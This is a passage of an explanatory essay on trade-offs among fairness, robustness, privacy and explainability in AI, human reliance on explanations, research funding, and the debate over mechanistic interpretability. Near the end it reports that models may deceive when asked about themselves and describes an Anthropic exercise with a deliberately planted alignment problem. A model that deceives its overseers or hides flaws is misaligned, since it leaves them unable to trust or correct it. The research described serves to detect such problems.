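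However, the budget also reversed the opportunity gap. The network had been more likely to recognise high-earning men than high-earning women, and afterwards it was more likely to recognise the women. The rate for high-earning men fell by 11.2 points and the rate for high-earning women rose by 6.2, a relative shift of 17.4 points. The gap reverses when this shift is larger than the original gap, which was 8.7 points. Rivas and Frank state this condition as part of a theorem, although it is simple arithmetic. The theorem also shows that a parity gap of zero is compatible with any opportunity gap. Much of the improvement in parity came from predicting fewer men to be high earners rather than more women, so a bank that narrowed its gap this way would mainly be refusing more men.

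A stricter budget can eliminate the benefit of robust training. At τ = 0.005, a logistic regression model's parity gap under attack fell to 0.25 points, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, below the 64.1% of the normally trained version.

The study covers one dataset and three repetitions. The opportunity gaps varied by about 5 points between repetitions, so the budget at which they reverse is uncertain. The training attack could change each entry by at most 0.1, a third of the limit for the strongest test attack. Rivas and Frank did not apply the fairness budget to normal training, so the results don't show whether combining the budget with adversarial training makes fairness harder to achieve.

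Other evidence on protected groups is mixed. Rivas and Frank cite a 2021 experiment by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training made a model trained on the same census data less fair, by a measure based on error rates. The 2022 survey *A.I. Robustness* describes a study of text classifiers in which methods that guarantee robustness to word substitutions also improved fairness.

### Experiments with privacy and several other aims

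Developers usually have more than two aims. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) considers every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and describes how improving one can harm another. The chapter highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) go further, stating that training techniques for improving one dimension of responsible AI consistently made others worse.

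The main evidence comes from *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* (Kemmerzell and Schreiner, 2024). They trained networks to classify gender on four sets of face images, applied methods aimed at one goal at a time, and measured the effects on the other goals. One method, local gradient alignment, trains a network to have similar gradients for similar images.

| Method | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Privacy | Accuracy |
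|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient alignment | Worse | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Differential privacy | Worse | Worse | Mixed | Better | Worse |
| Data augmentation (more varied training images) | Slightly worse | Better | Better | Slightly worse | Better |

Training for fairness made only the most biased models fairer. It made the others less fair, less explainable and less robust. No method improved everything, but data augmentation improved three of the five properties with little harm to the other two, so the word "consistently" in the AI Index is too strong. In these experiments, two methods improved both explainability and robustness but reduced fairness. A regulator who dropped the explainability requirement to protect fairness would therefore still have faced the conflict between fairness and robustness.

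Differential privacy reduced accuracy the most, by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations, according to Stanford HAI. It limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person. Engineers usually cap each record's influence on the weights and add enough random noise that changing one person's record alters the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor.

Noise harms small groups most. Suppose a bank publishes how many borrowers in each group repaid, and adds noise of about 20 to each count. The noise shifts the repayment rate by 0.2 percentage points in a group of 10,000, but by 10 points in a group of 200. Training a network is more complicated, but similar gaps appear. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) cites experiments on faces, tweets and wildlife photographs in which private training widened the accuracy gap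 between an under-represented class and the majority.

Privacy protections also make explanations worse. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that the quality of saliency maps falls as the privacy guarantee becomes stricter. Private counterfactual explanations also require larger changes to ensure that the decision is reversed. For example, a refused borrower might hear that she needs an income of 38,000 when 34,000 would have been enough.

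The AI Index's other evidence varies in value. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif and colleagues, 2025) examines institutions that train a shared model without exchanging their data. On brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy lowered accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. This study directly tests the effect of changing one aim. Cecchini and colleagues' comparison of 11 language models doesn't test that effect. GPT-4 was the most robust and Llama 2 7B the best at avoiding toxic answers, but different companies built the models in different ways, so the ranking doesn't show that making either model better at one thing would make it worse at the other.

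### Which conflicts can better methods reduce?

Some conflicts between fairness measures follow from arithmetic. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan, and a bank can predict perfectly who will. If it lends to everyone who would repay and no one else, it satisfies equality of opportunity but approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other. To approve 60% of both, it could refuse a quarter of the people in group A who would repay, but that violates equality of opportunity. It could restore equality of opportunity by also refusing a quarter of the people in group B who would repay, but to keep approvals at 60% it would then have to lend to 150 people who will default for every 1,000 applicants from group B. No model can give the bank perfect accuracy, equal approval rates and equality of opportunity while repayment rates differ. *Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley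 and colleagues, 2025) discusses other fairness measures that are incompatible under realistic conditions.

A proof cited in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* also shows that no classifier with more than trivial accuracy can satisfy both exact equality of opportunity and exact differential privacy. Under exact privacy, if training can produce a model from one dataset, it must still be able to produce that model after one record changes. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so the model would have to be exactly fair on all of them, which no useful classifier can be. The proof does not rule out a private model with a small fairness gap.

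The gap between easy and hard classes is more flexible, because it depends on what engineers choose to minimise. In the car and cat example, they could leave the boundary at −0.34 and keep the classes almost equally robust, but the average error under attack would be 2.3 points higher. Using a measurement that varies less among cats would reduce the conflict itself.

Xu and colleagues similarly changed the training, giving more weight to the classes with the most errors and training vulnerable classes against larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, the worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, and the average fell from 56.4% to 52.7%, but average error on unaltered photographs rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On house numbers, all of these errors fell, so some of the original method's errors there were avoidable.

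*Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still called the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports improved robustness on both the five easier and the five harder CIFAR-10 classes. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure the gaps between classes in an existing model without attacking or retraining it.

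The drawbacks of protecting privacy also depend partly on the method. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) suggests that fairness may vary with ordinary training choices, such as how many examples the software processes at once. In the study by Wasif and colleagues, two methods that use encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), a dissertation on Alzheimer's scans, reports better accuracy from noise that adapts during training than from fixed noise. But it does not fully establish how much privacy the adaptive noise provides, so some of the extra accuracy may come from weaker protection for patients.

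## Do people decide better when they are given explanations?

Better training removes only some of a network's errors, so many organisations leave the final decision to a person. The bank could have a loan officer decide each application after reading it together with the network's advice, and some laws require this kind of human oversight. In controlled experiments, adding explanations improves decisions very little on average. An explanation might help the officer follow the advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but in some experiments explanations led people to accept more wrong advice.

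### Persuasion can raise or lower accuracy

Suppose the officer has to predict whether each applicant would repay, and the network's own prediction is right for 80% of them. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. There are only two possible answers, so she is right when she accepts correct advice and also when she rejects wrong advice:

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%.

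The bank then adds explanations, and she finds the advice more convincing. She now accepts 90% of the correct predictions and 70% of the wrong ones, and her accuracy rises to

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

Her overreliance has increased, since she accepts more wrong advice than before. She does better overall only because the network is usually right. With a network that is right 60% of the time, the same change in her behaviour would lower her accuracy from 68% to 66%.

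If the network is right a share *a* of the time, and explanations raise her acceptance of correct advice by *c* and of wrong advice by *w*, her accuracy changes by

*a* × *c* − (1 − *a*) × *w*.

In this example *c* is 10 points and *w* is 20, so the explanations improve decisions if the network is right more than two-thirds of the time and worsen them if it is right less often. An experimenter who tests only a very accurate system can therefore find a benefit even if the explanations make people worse at telling good advice from bad.

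The officer's 78% is also below the network's 80%, so the bank would make fewer mistakes if the network decided alone. She improves on the network only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If explanations led her to accept 90% of the correct predictions but only 30% of the wrong ones, her accuracy would be 86%. Researchers use the term "complementary performance" when a person and a system together are more accurate than either alone.

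### Reviews, apartments and patients

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations produce complementary performance, where a person and a system together do better than either alone. Earlier experiments had found benefits only where the system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. In that situation, explanations can help just by persuading people to follow the system. The researchers therefore used systems about as accurate as the participants. In two of the three datasets, people judged whether reviews of books or beers were positive or negative. The teams did achieve complementary performance, but explanations didn't increase their advantage. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

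A readable model might protect people better than an explanation added to a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments on 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Four groups had help from a linear model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and they either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. A fifth group had no model. The two models made the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

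After practicing on ten apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates, because its predictions were more accurate than the estimates people gave after seeing them.

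The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was much too high. People who could see the weights, including the one that caused the error, corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. On a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

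The other two experiments suggest a reason. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared for participants who read a note pointing out an apartment's unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

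This need not contradict the pneumonia study, where a readable model exposed the dangerous rule about asthma, because Caruana and colleagues were examining the model, while the participants here were pricing apartments one at a time. Similarly, a bank's engineers could find a bad weight in a points table before anyone used it, while a loan officer working through forty applications could miss its effect on any one of them.

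In a 2023 JAMA trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and some of the advice they saw came from a deliberately biased model. The biased advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and explanations didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

### When people check the advice

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading, so overreliance is not an unavoidable human weakness. Suppose the network is wrong about one applicant in five and each mistake costs the officer £10 of her bonus. If checking catches every error, it saves her £2 per application on average. She would probably check if it took a minute but not if it took half an hour.

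In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the money at stake, all affected how much people overrelied on the AI, and under some conditions explanations reduced overreliance. This is good evidence that the disappointing results elsewhere depend partly on how the studies were set up. The finding may not carry over to lending, though, because a loan officer can't check a prediction about next year's repayments, however clear the explanation, as easily as anyone can check a route through a maze by following it to the exit.

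Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured how long people spend on explanations. They analysed data from 283 people who each predicted whether 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first prediction, saw the system's advice, and then made a final prediction. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the advice, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a text.

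In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on this step. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received that explanation missed the instruction. That figure exaggerates how careless people were, because the student was the easiest of the 15 and the advice agreed with everyone's first choice, so there was little reason to read on. Across all the cases, people took about 46% less time over the final choice when the advice agreed with their first one, after adjusting for other influences.

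Saving time this way is sensible, but it leaves a gap in human oversight. If the officer and the network share a bias about a district, the advice will match her first impression and she will hardly look at the explanation that might have revealed the bias.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. The system was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%, so participants would have done slightly better by copying it every time. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the harder students.

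An organisation can also try to make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Spillner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this and two similar measures reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, although participants liked them less. The third apartment experiment is consistent with this. These measures change the officer's routine, and a bank could adopt them without any explanation method.

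### The pooled evidence

Experiments differ in their tasks, systems and participants, so a meta-analysis, which combines many of them statistically, gives a better idea of the typical effect than any one experiment. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026, Journal of Decision Systems) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. The effect is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by how much accuracy typically varies from person to person.

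People given a system's advice with explanations did better than people given no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). That difference combines the effects of the advice and the explanations. People given both did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given the advice alone (0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of accuracy between people were 10 percentage points, advice with explanations would raise accuracy by about 5 points over no help, and adding explanations to the advice would raise it by less than 1 point.

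Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws such as poor randomisation or selective reporting had distorted its result. The table shows the effect of explanations beyond that of advice alone.

| Studies | Added effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

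The effect of explanations in the most reliable studies could easily be zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. Counterfactual explanations are better suited to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change than to someone who has to classify a case quickly, so the last figure is not a fair measure of their value.

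A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used 370 results from 74 studies to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse than the better partner, but it did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Giving people explanations did not produce an advantage.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that most gave people almost no chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 included conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48), on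 a scale like Haag's. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on only 24 results.

A plausible reason is that feedback shows people which explanations accompany good advice. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues treat the link as a correlation. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks where good clues were easier to find.

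If explanations need feedback to be useful, lending is a poor place to use them. A loan officer waits months or years for feedback on the loans she grants and gets none on those she refuses. The bank could give her some practice on old loans with known outcomes, but these would also be loans that somebody had approved.

### Whether explanations tell people anything new

An average effect near zero could mean that people ignored useful information, or that the explanations contained none. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to tell these apart, starting with an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how applications, predictions and repayment are related. Because software calculates the explanation from the application and the network's prediction, an ideal reasoner who has both learns nothing more from the explanation about whether the applicant will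 repay. Explanations can help the officer only because she doesn't use all the information in the application on her own.

The method then measures how much decisions could improve. Suppose 60% of applicants would repay. Someone who knows only this figure predicts repayment for everyone and is right 60% of the time. If the ideal reasoner reaches 80% with the full applications, using them well can add at most 20 points to that simple guess. If the ideal reasoner sees only the officer's own decisions and reaches 74%, she is missing 6 of those points. Guo and colleagues then add the explanation to her decisions. If the ideal reasoner still reaches only 74%, the explanation by itself contains nothing about repayment that she hadn't already used. It could still help indirectly, by drawing her attention to something in the application.

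Guo and colleagues applied this to the book and beer reviews from Bansal's experiments and to Lai and Tan's experiment, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The table shows how much each type of explanation changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words (LIME) | +10 | 7 to 13 |
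| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | For the likelier answer | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | For both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Book reviews | Written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | For the likelier answer | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | For both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Beer reviews | Written by experts | 0 | −1 to 1 |

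For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Most readers can tell whether a review is positive, so highlighting the word "delicious" doesn't help them much. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure before the experiment. But people were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the explanations for those did contain information they had missed.

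The effect of the random highlighting is harder to explain. It can't show anyone which words are suspicious, yet it raised accuracy almost as much as the real explanations did. It may have made people follow a system that was better at the task than they were, or it may have made them read more slowly. Either way, a rise in accuracy does not prove that people understood the system, and an experiment needs a group given meaningless explanations to rule out these other causes.

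The method also works without new participants. Guo and colleagues applied it to deciding from chest X-rays whether a patient needs a biopsy, using existing radiology reports to infer what doctors would have decided. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar case added little to those decisions by themselves, although the X-rays and other patient data contained much information that the decisions had missed. A hospital could run this check before paying for an explanation tool.

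### Explanations in conversation

Most of these experiments used fixed charts, highlights or texts. A language model could instead answer a person's questions about a prediction. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preliminary experiment, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, with 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions. Participants predicted how many bicycles would be rented in a given hour, with help from an additive model like the one in the pneumonia study. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made mistakes that people could notice, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

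All participants saw the model's curves. One group could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the other could consult a fixed list of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases and learned after each one how many bicycles people had rented. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance.

Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The two groups hardly differed, with an average error of 101 with the assistant and 98 with the fixed list. Participants correctly answered about half of the questions on how the model worked and about a third of those on where it went wrong, which is better than guessing but not impressive.

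Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this result much, but their figures are compatible with anything from about 10 rentals in the assistant's favour to about 15 against it. The experiment also doesn't show that explanations helped people beat the model, because both groups had them. Participants also knew the model was flawed, received feedback during practice, and could use common sense about cycling in the wind. The researchers plan a larger study that varies the explanations, the assistance and the feedback separately.

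### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

The evidence is thin for the size of the field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". Of these, only 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

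This figure is a minimum, and the true figure is probably higher. The researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers, and their search phrases included "user test" and "user trial" but not "user study", so the search would miss the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, whose abstract mentions only "user studies". Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that only about one in five included an evaluation with users. That survey is a better guide to work on new methods at those conferences.

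Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Some researchers tested tools for doctors or pilots on college students, and others had only two or three experts. Some only asked people whether they found the system explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously bad alternative. Those answers are weak evidence of whether anyone would decide better. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither people's opinions of an explanation nor their success at predicting the system's output reliably indicated how well they made the actual decision.

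### Regulators, auditors and refused applicants

In the experiments above, people mostly judge separate cases for which the researchers already know the right answer. More realistic studies also need cases with known answers. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested doctors in a simulated intensive-care room, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Three doctors on the research team designed the cases, and others checked in advance which treatments were safe, with 93% agreement.

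A regulator who examines a bank has no such key. She wants to know whether the network makes a certain kind of mistake, not whether one applicant will repay. She may have weeks, can ask for more records, and can run the network on cases of her own. If Vasconcelos is right that people weigh the effort of studying an explanation against the benefit, the regulator has far more reason to study one than someone who earns a few dollars for pricing apartments. The bank may also have chosen the explanation to mislead her, a danger these experiments leave out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator who asks why someone was denied a loan may need something different from an engineer or a manager.

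Guo and colleagues included one task that resembles an audit, in which auditors decided whether a language model's training data had contained toxic comments. The explanations listed the features that had mattered most inside the model, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool from mechanistic interpretability. Seeing one feature didn't help the auditors, but seeing five raised their accuracy by 4 points. The three most important features already contained nearly all the useful information, so the auditors were using only part of it. But these auditors were simulated by another language model, and human auditors might do better or worse.

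The refused applicant differs even more from a participant in an experiment. Guo and colleagues prove that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner, but they assume that the reasoner can see everything the network used. The applicant usually can't, because she hasn't seen the bank's file. If she reads in the refusal letter that she missed a payment in March, and she knows she made it, she has learned something new and can tell the bank about the error. The letter would be valuable even if explanations never made a loan officer more accurate.

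The experiments give one reason to worry about the applicant. If explanations make officers more willing to accept wrong advice, a plausible letter might also persuade her to accept a wrongful refusal. None of the experiments above measured this, but researchers could do so by giving explanations to some refused applicants and not to others, then counting how many appealed and how many wrongful refusals the bank reversed.

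## Does work on explanation take effort from robustness, fairness and alignment?

Suh and colleagues found more than 18,000 papers on explainable AI, few of which seem to have tested an explanation on people. Explanation research has taken a lot of effort from robustness and fairness if the researchers who wrote these papers would otherwise have worked on those aims, but none if they would have worked on something unrelated. The available figures give little sign that explanation has crowded out the other aims, but they mostly count papers and companies rather than hours or money, so they can't settle the question.

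### What crowding-out would look like

The shift of effort from other work to explanation is easiest to see when the budget is fixed. If a new law required better refusal letters and a bank moved two engineers from testing to that work, its staff lists would show the loss. Testing would lose nobody if the bank hired two more engineers instead.

When budgets grow, the comparison needs a control group. Suppose the law covers only some banks. Over three years, weekly hours of robustness testing rise from 100 to 110 at the banks that must explain their decisions and from 100 to 130 at similar banks that need not. The estimated effect of the law is

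(110 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −20 hours,

even though testing increased everywhere. If testing at the other banks had risen only to 105 hours, the estimate would be +5, perhaps because engineers who prepare explanations notice more things to test. So when explanation and testing both grow, explanation may have slowed the growth of testing, helped it, or made no difference.

The number of papers is a rougher measure of effort than hours worked, because one paper may take two people a month and another twenty people a year. A paper can also serve two aims, such as explanation and fairness when it uses SHAP to find the source of a gap between groups.

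### What the publication counts show

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) grouped papers by their citations. They used keyword searches and read samples of titles and abstracts to select eight groups, which contained 15,197 papers. Three groups on robustness contained 6,154 papers, and two on interpretability contained 5,004. The rest were about reward learning, which trains a system to work out what people want it to do. Research on both robustness and interpretability grew rapidly in the late 2010s.

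These figures probably understate the work on robustness. According to CSET's *Who Cares About Trust*, terms such as "robustness" and "reliability" appear throughout AI research, while "explainability" and "interpretability" are concentrated in fewer groups of papers. An engineer who checks whether a traffic-sign detector works in fog is studying robustness, but may cite mostly other papers on traffic signs.

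Toner and Acharya's regional figures come closest to a comparison with a control group. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability papers. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data-protection law may have encouraged this work, because researchers expected a legal duty to explain decisions. European work on robustness grew at almost the same rate as in a group of countries outside the main research powers. It should have grown more slowly if the expected duty had drawn Europeans away from robustness. This is weak evidence against crowding-out, since those countries differ from Europe in many other ways.

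In addition, many researchers work outside all these fields. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's data project ETO, estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety, broadly defined, between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312%, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. Explanation research could therefore double by recruiting only from the other 98%.

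Stanford HAI counts papers by topic at six leading AI conferences, using keywords. A paper can count under more than one topic.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Fairness and bias | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Privacy and data governance | 213 | 186 | 248 |

Over these two years, papers on transparency and explainability increased by 3%, while those on fairness and on security and safety more than doubled. In 2024 the number of explainability papers fell while the number of fairness papers nearly doubled, as one would expect if fairness had crowded out explanation. But the counts don't show whether anyone switched topics, and a keyword search can miss papers when researchers change their vocabulary.

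A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then divided the 2,328 safety papers among 17 topics. The largest were interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave (286). Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

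That change of places doesn't necessarily mean that one topic crowded out another, because all of safety research was growing quickly. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 370 in 2024, so a topic could lose its lead and still gain papers. The count is also a poor guide to the wider dispute because of its categories. Most research on explaining loan decisions would be classed as explainable AI, and most research on group fairness as ethics, so the 657 papers include little of either. The people who made the count acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are fuzzy.

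### Money, staff and the cost of compliance

Company surveys measure effort a little more directly. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders outside China which AI risks their organisations were actively reducing. Between 2024 and 2025, the share working on explainability fell from 26% to 23%, and the share working on fairness fell from 29% to 22%. The share working on inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, and the share working on cybersecurity rose from 53% to 61%. If companies had been moving effort from fairness to explanation, the explainability figure should have risen. But the survey counts a company that assigns one person to a risk the same as one that assigns a hundred.

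The survey also covered spending on responsible AI as a whole, including specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. Most organisations with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. The figures don't separate explanation from robustness or fairness. Limited resources or budgets were a main obstacle for 48% of respondents, so work on explanation could take resources from the other goals in many organisations. More respondents (59%) named gaps in knowledge and training.

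Doshi-Velez and colleagues feared that a general duty to explain would burden small companies most. If storing the data behind each decision and preparing explanations cost $1 million a year, that would take 2% of a $50 million budget but 20% of a $5 million one. The actual burden depends on how much the cost rises with the number of decisions, and on what work the money would otherwise have paid for. For example, the time a lawyer spends reviewing refusal letters could not have gone to adversarial training. A useful study of compliance costs would record engineers' hours by task before and after the duty took effect, and count the errors they found while preparing explanations.

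Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner computations, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to a rough figure in Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Whether this growth took effort from robustness research depends more on where those people came from than on how many there are. Robustness research loses effort when an engineer who used to build defences against attacks moves to interpretability, but not when a neuroscientist does.

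A funder with a fixed budget has to choose among topics, so its grants are a good place to look for one topic crowding out another. In the 2026 count, 120 safety papers credited the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and no other philanthropic funder had more than 10. The acknowledgments don't include the size of the grants or what else the money might have supported. One funder's choices also have limited influence over the field, since only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full text had a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations or funders on the researchers' list.

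Government funding for interpretability would shrink other research if agencies had to find the money in their existing budgets, but it wouldn't have to if Congress provided extra money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* asks the American government to make interpretability a strategic research priority, which agencies would reflect in their budgets. It also proposes prizes, tax credits, and a preference for interpretable systems when the government buys AI. The memo accepts that safety also needs evaluations and methods of controlling AI systems, but it doesn't propose how to divide the money.

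### Amodei's case for investing more

The argument over priorities is most explicit in research on large language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that many risks of these models are hard to assess because nobody understands their internal mechanisms. For instance, asking a model whether it is deceptive is an unreliable way to find out. He wants a test, like a brain scan, that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model before a company releases it.

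Amodei expected interpretability to reach that point within five to ten years, but thought extremely capable AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet, because the methods were too immature to specify in law.

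Part of his optimism comes from sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the model's internal values *h* as a combination of a few more meaningful features. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|,

where *d*ᵢ is the pattern of internal values for feature *i* and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The first term is the part of *h* that the features fail to reproduce. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, much as the lasso does in a linear formula. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

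He also cites an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those made productive use of interpretability tools. This is better evidence than a convincing picture of a network's insides, because the teams' answers could be checked against the known problem. But a problem that emerges in ordinary training might be harder to recognise than a planted one. The teams' success also doesn't establish how much the tools contributed. Measuring that would require comparing teams that differ only in whether they have the tools.

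Amodei also has a commercial interest. He writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors, especially in industries where customers value explanations, and he presents this as a reason for other companies to invest in it. His commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from outside Anthropic, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### The case against the mechanistic programme

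Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and meteorologists don't forecast by following every molecule. To be usable by a person, an explanation of an advanced model would have to reduce terabytes of weights to perhaps a paragraph. A summary that short has to leave out the rare cases in which the model is most likely to do something dangerous.

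Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. In 2021 researchers found that one unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months locating the units that a model with 70 billion parameters used for a single task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those units explained the model's behaviour less well. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources, because overinvestment may lead people to neglect more effective methods.

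The argument from compression is strong against the complete explanation of a model that the most ambitious researchers wanted, but much weaker against a search for one particular fault. A bank that wants to know whether its network uses the postcode needs to understand only one part of the network. The list of failures also includes saliency maps for image classifiers, which are only loosely related to tracing the computations in a language model.

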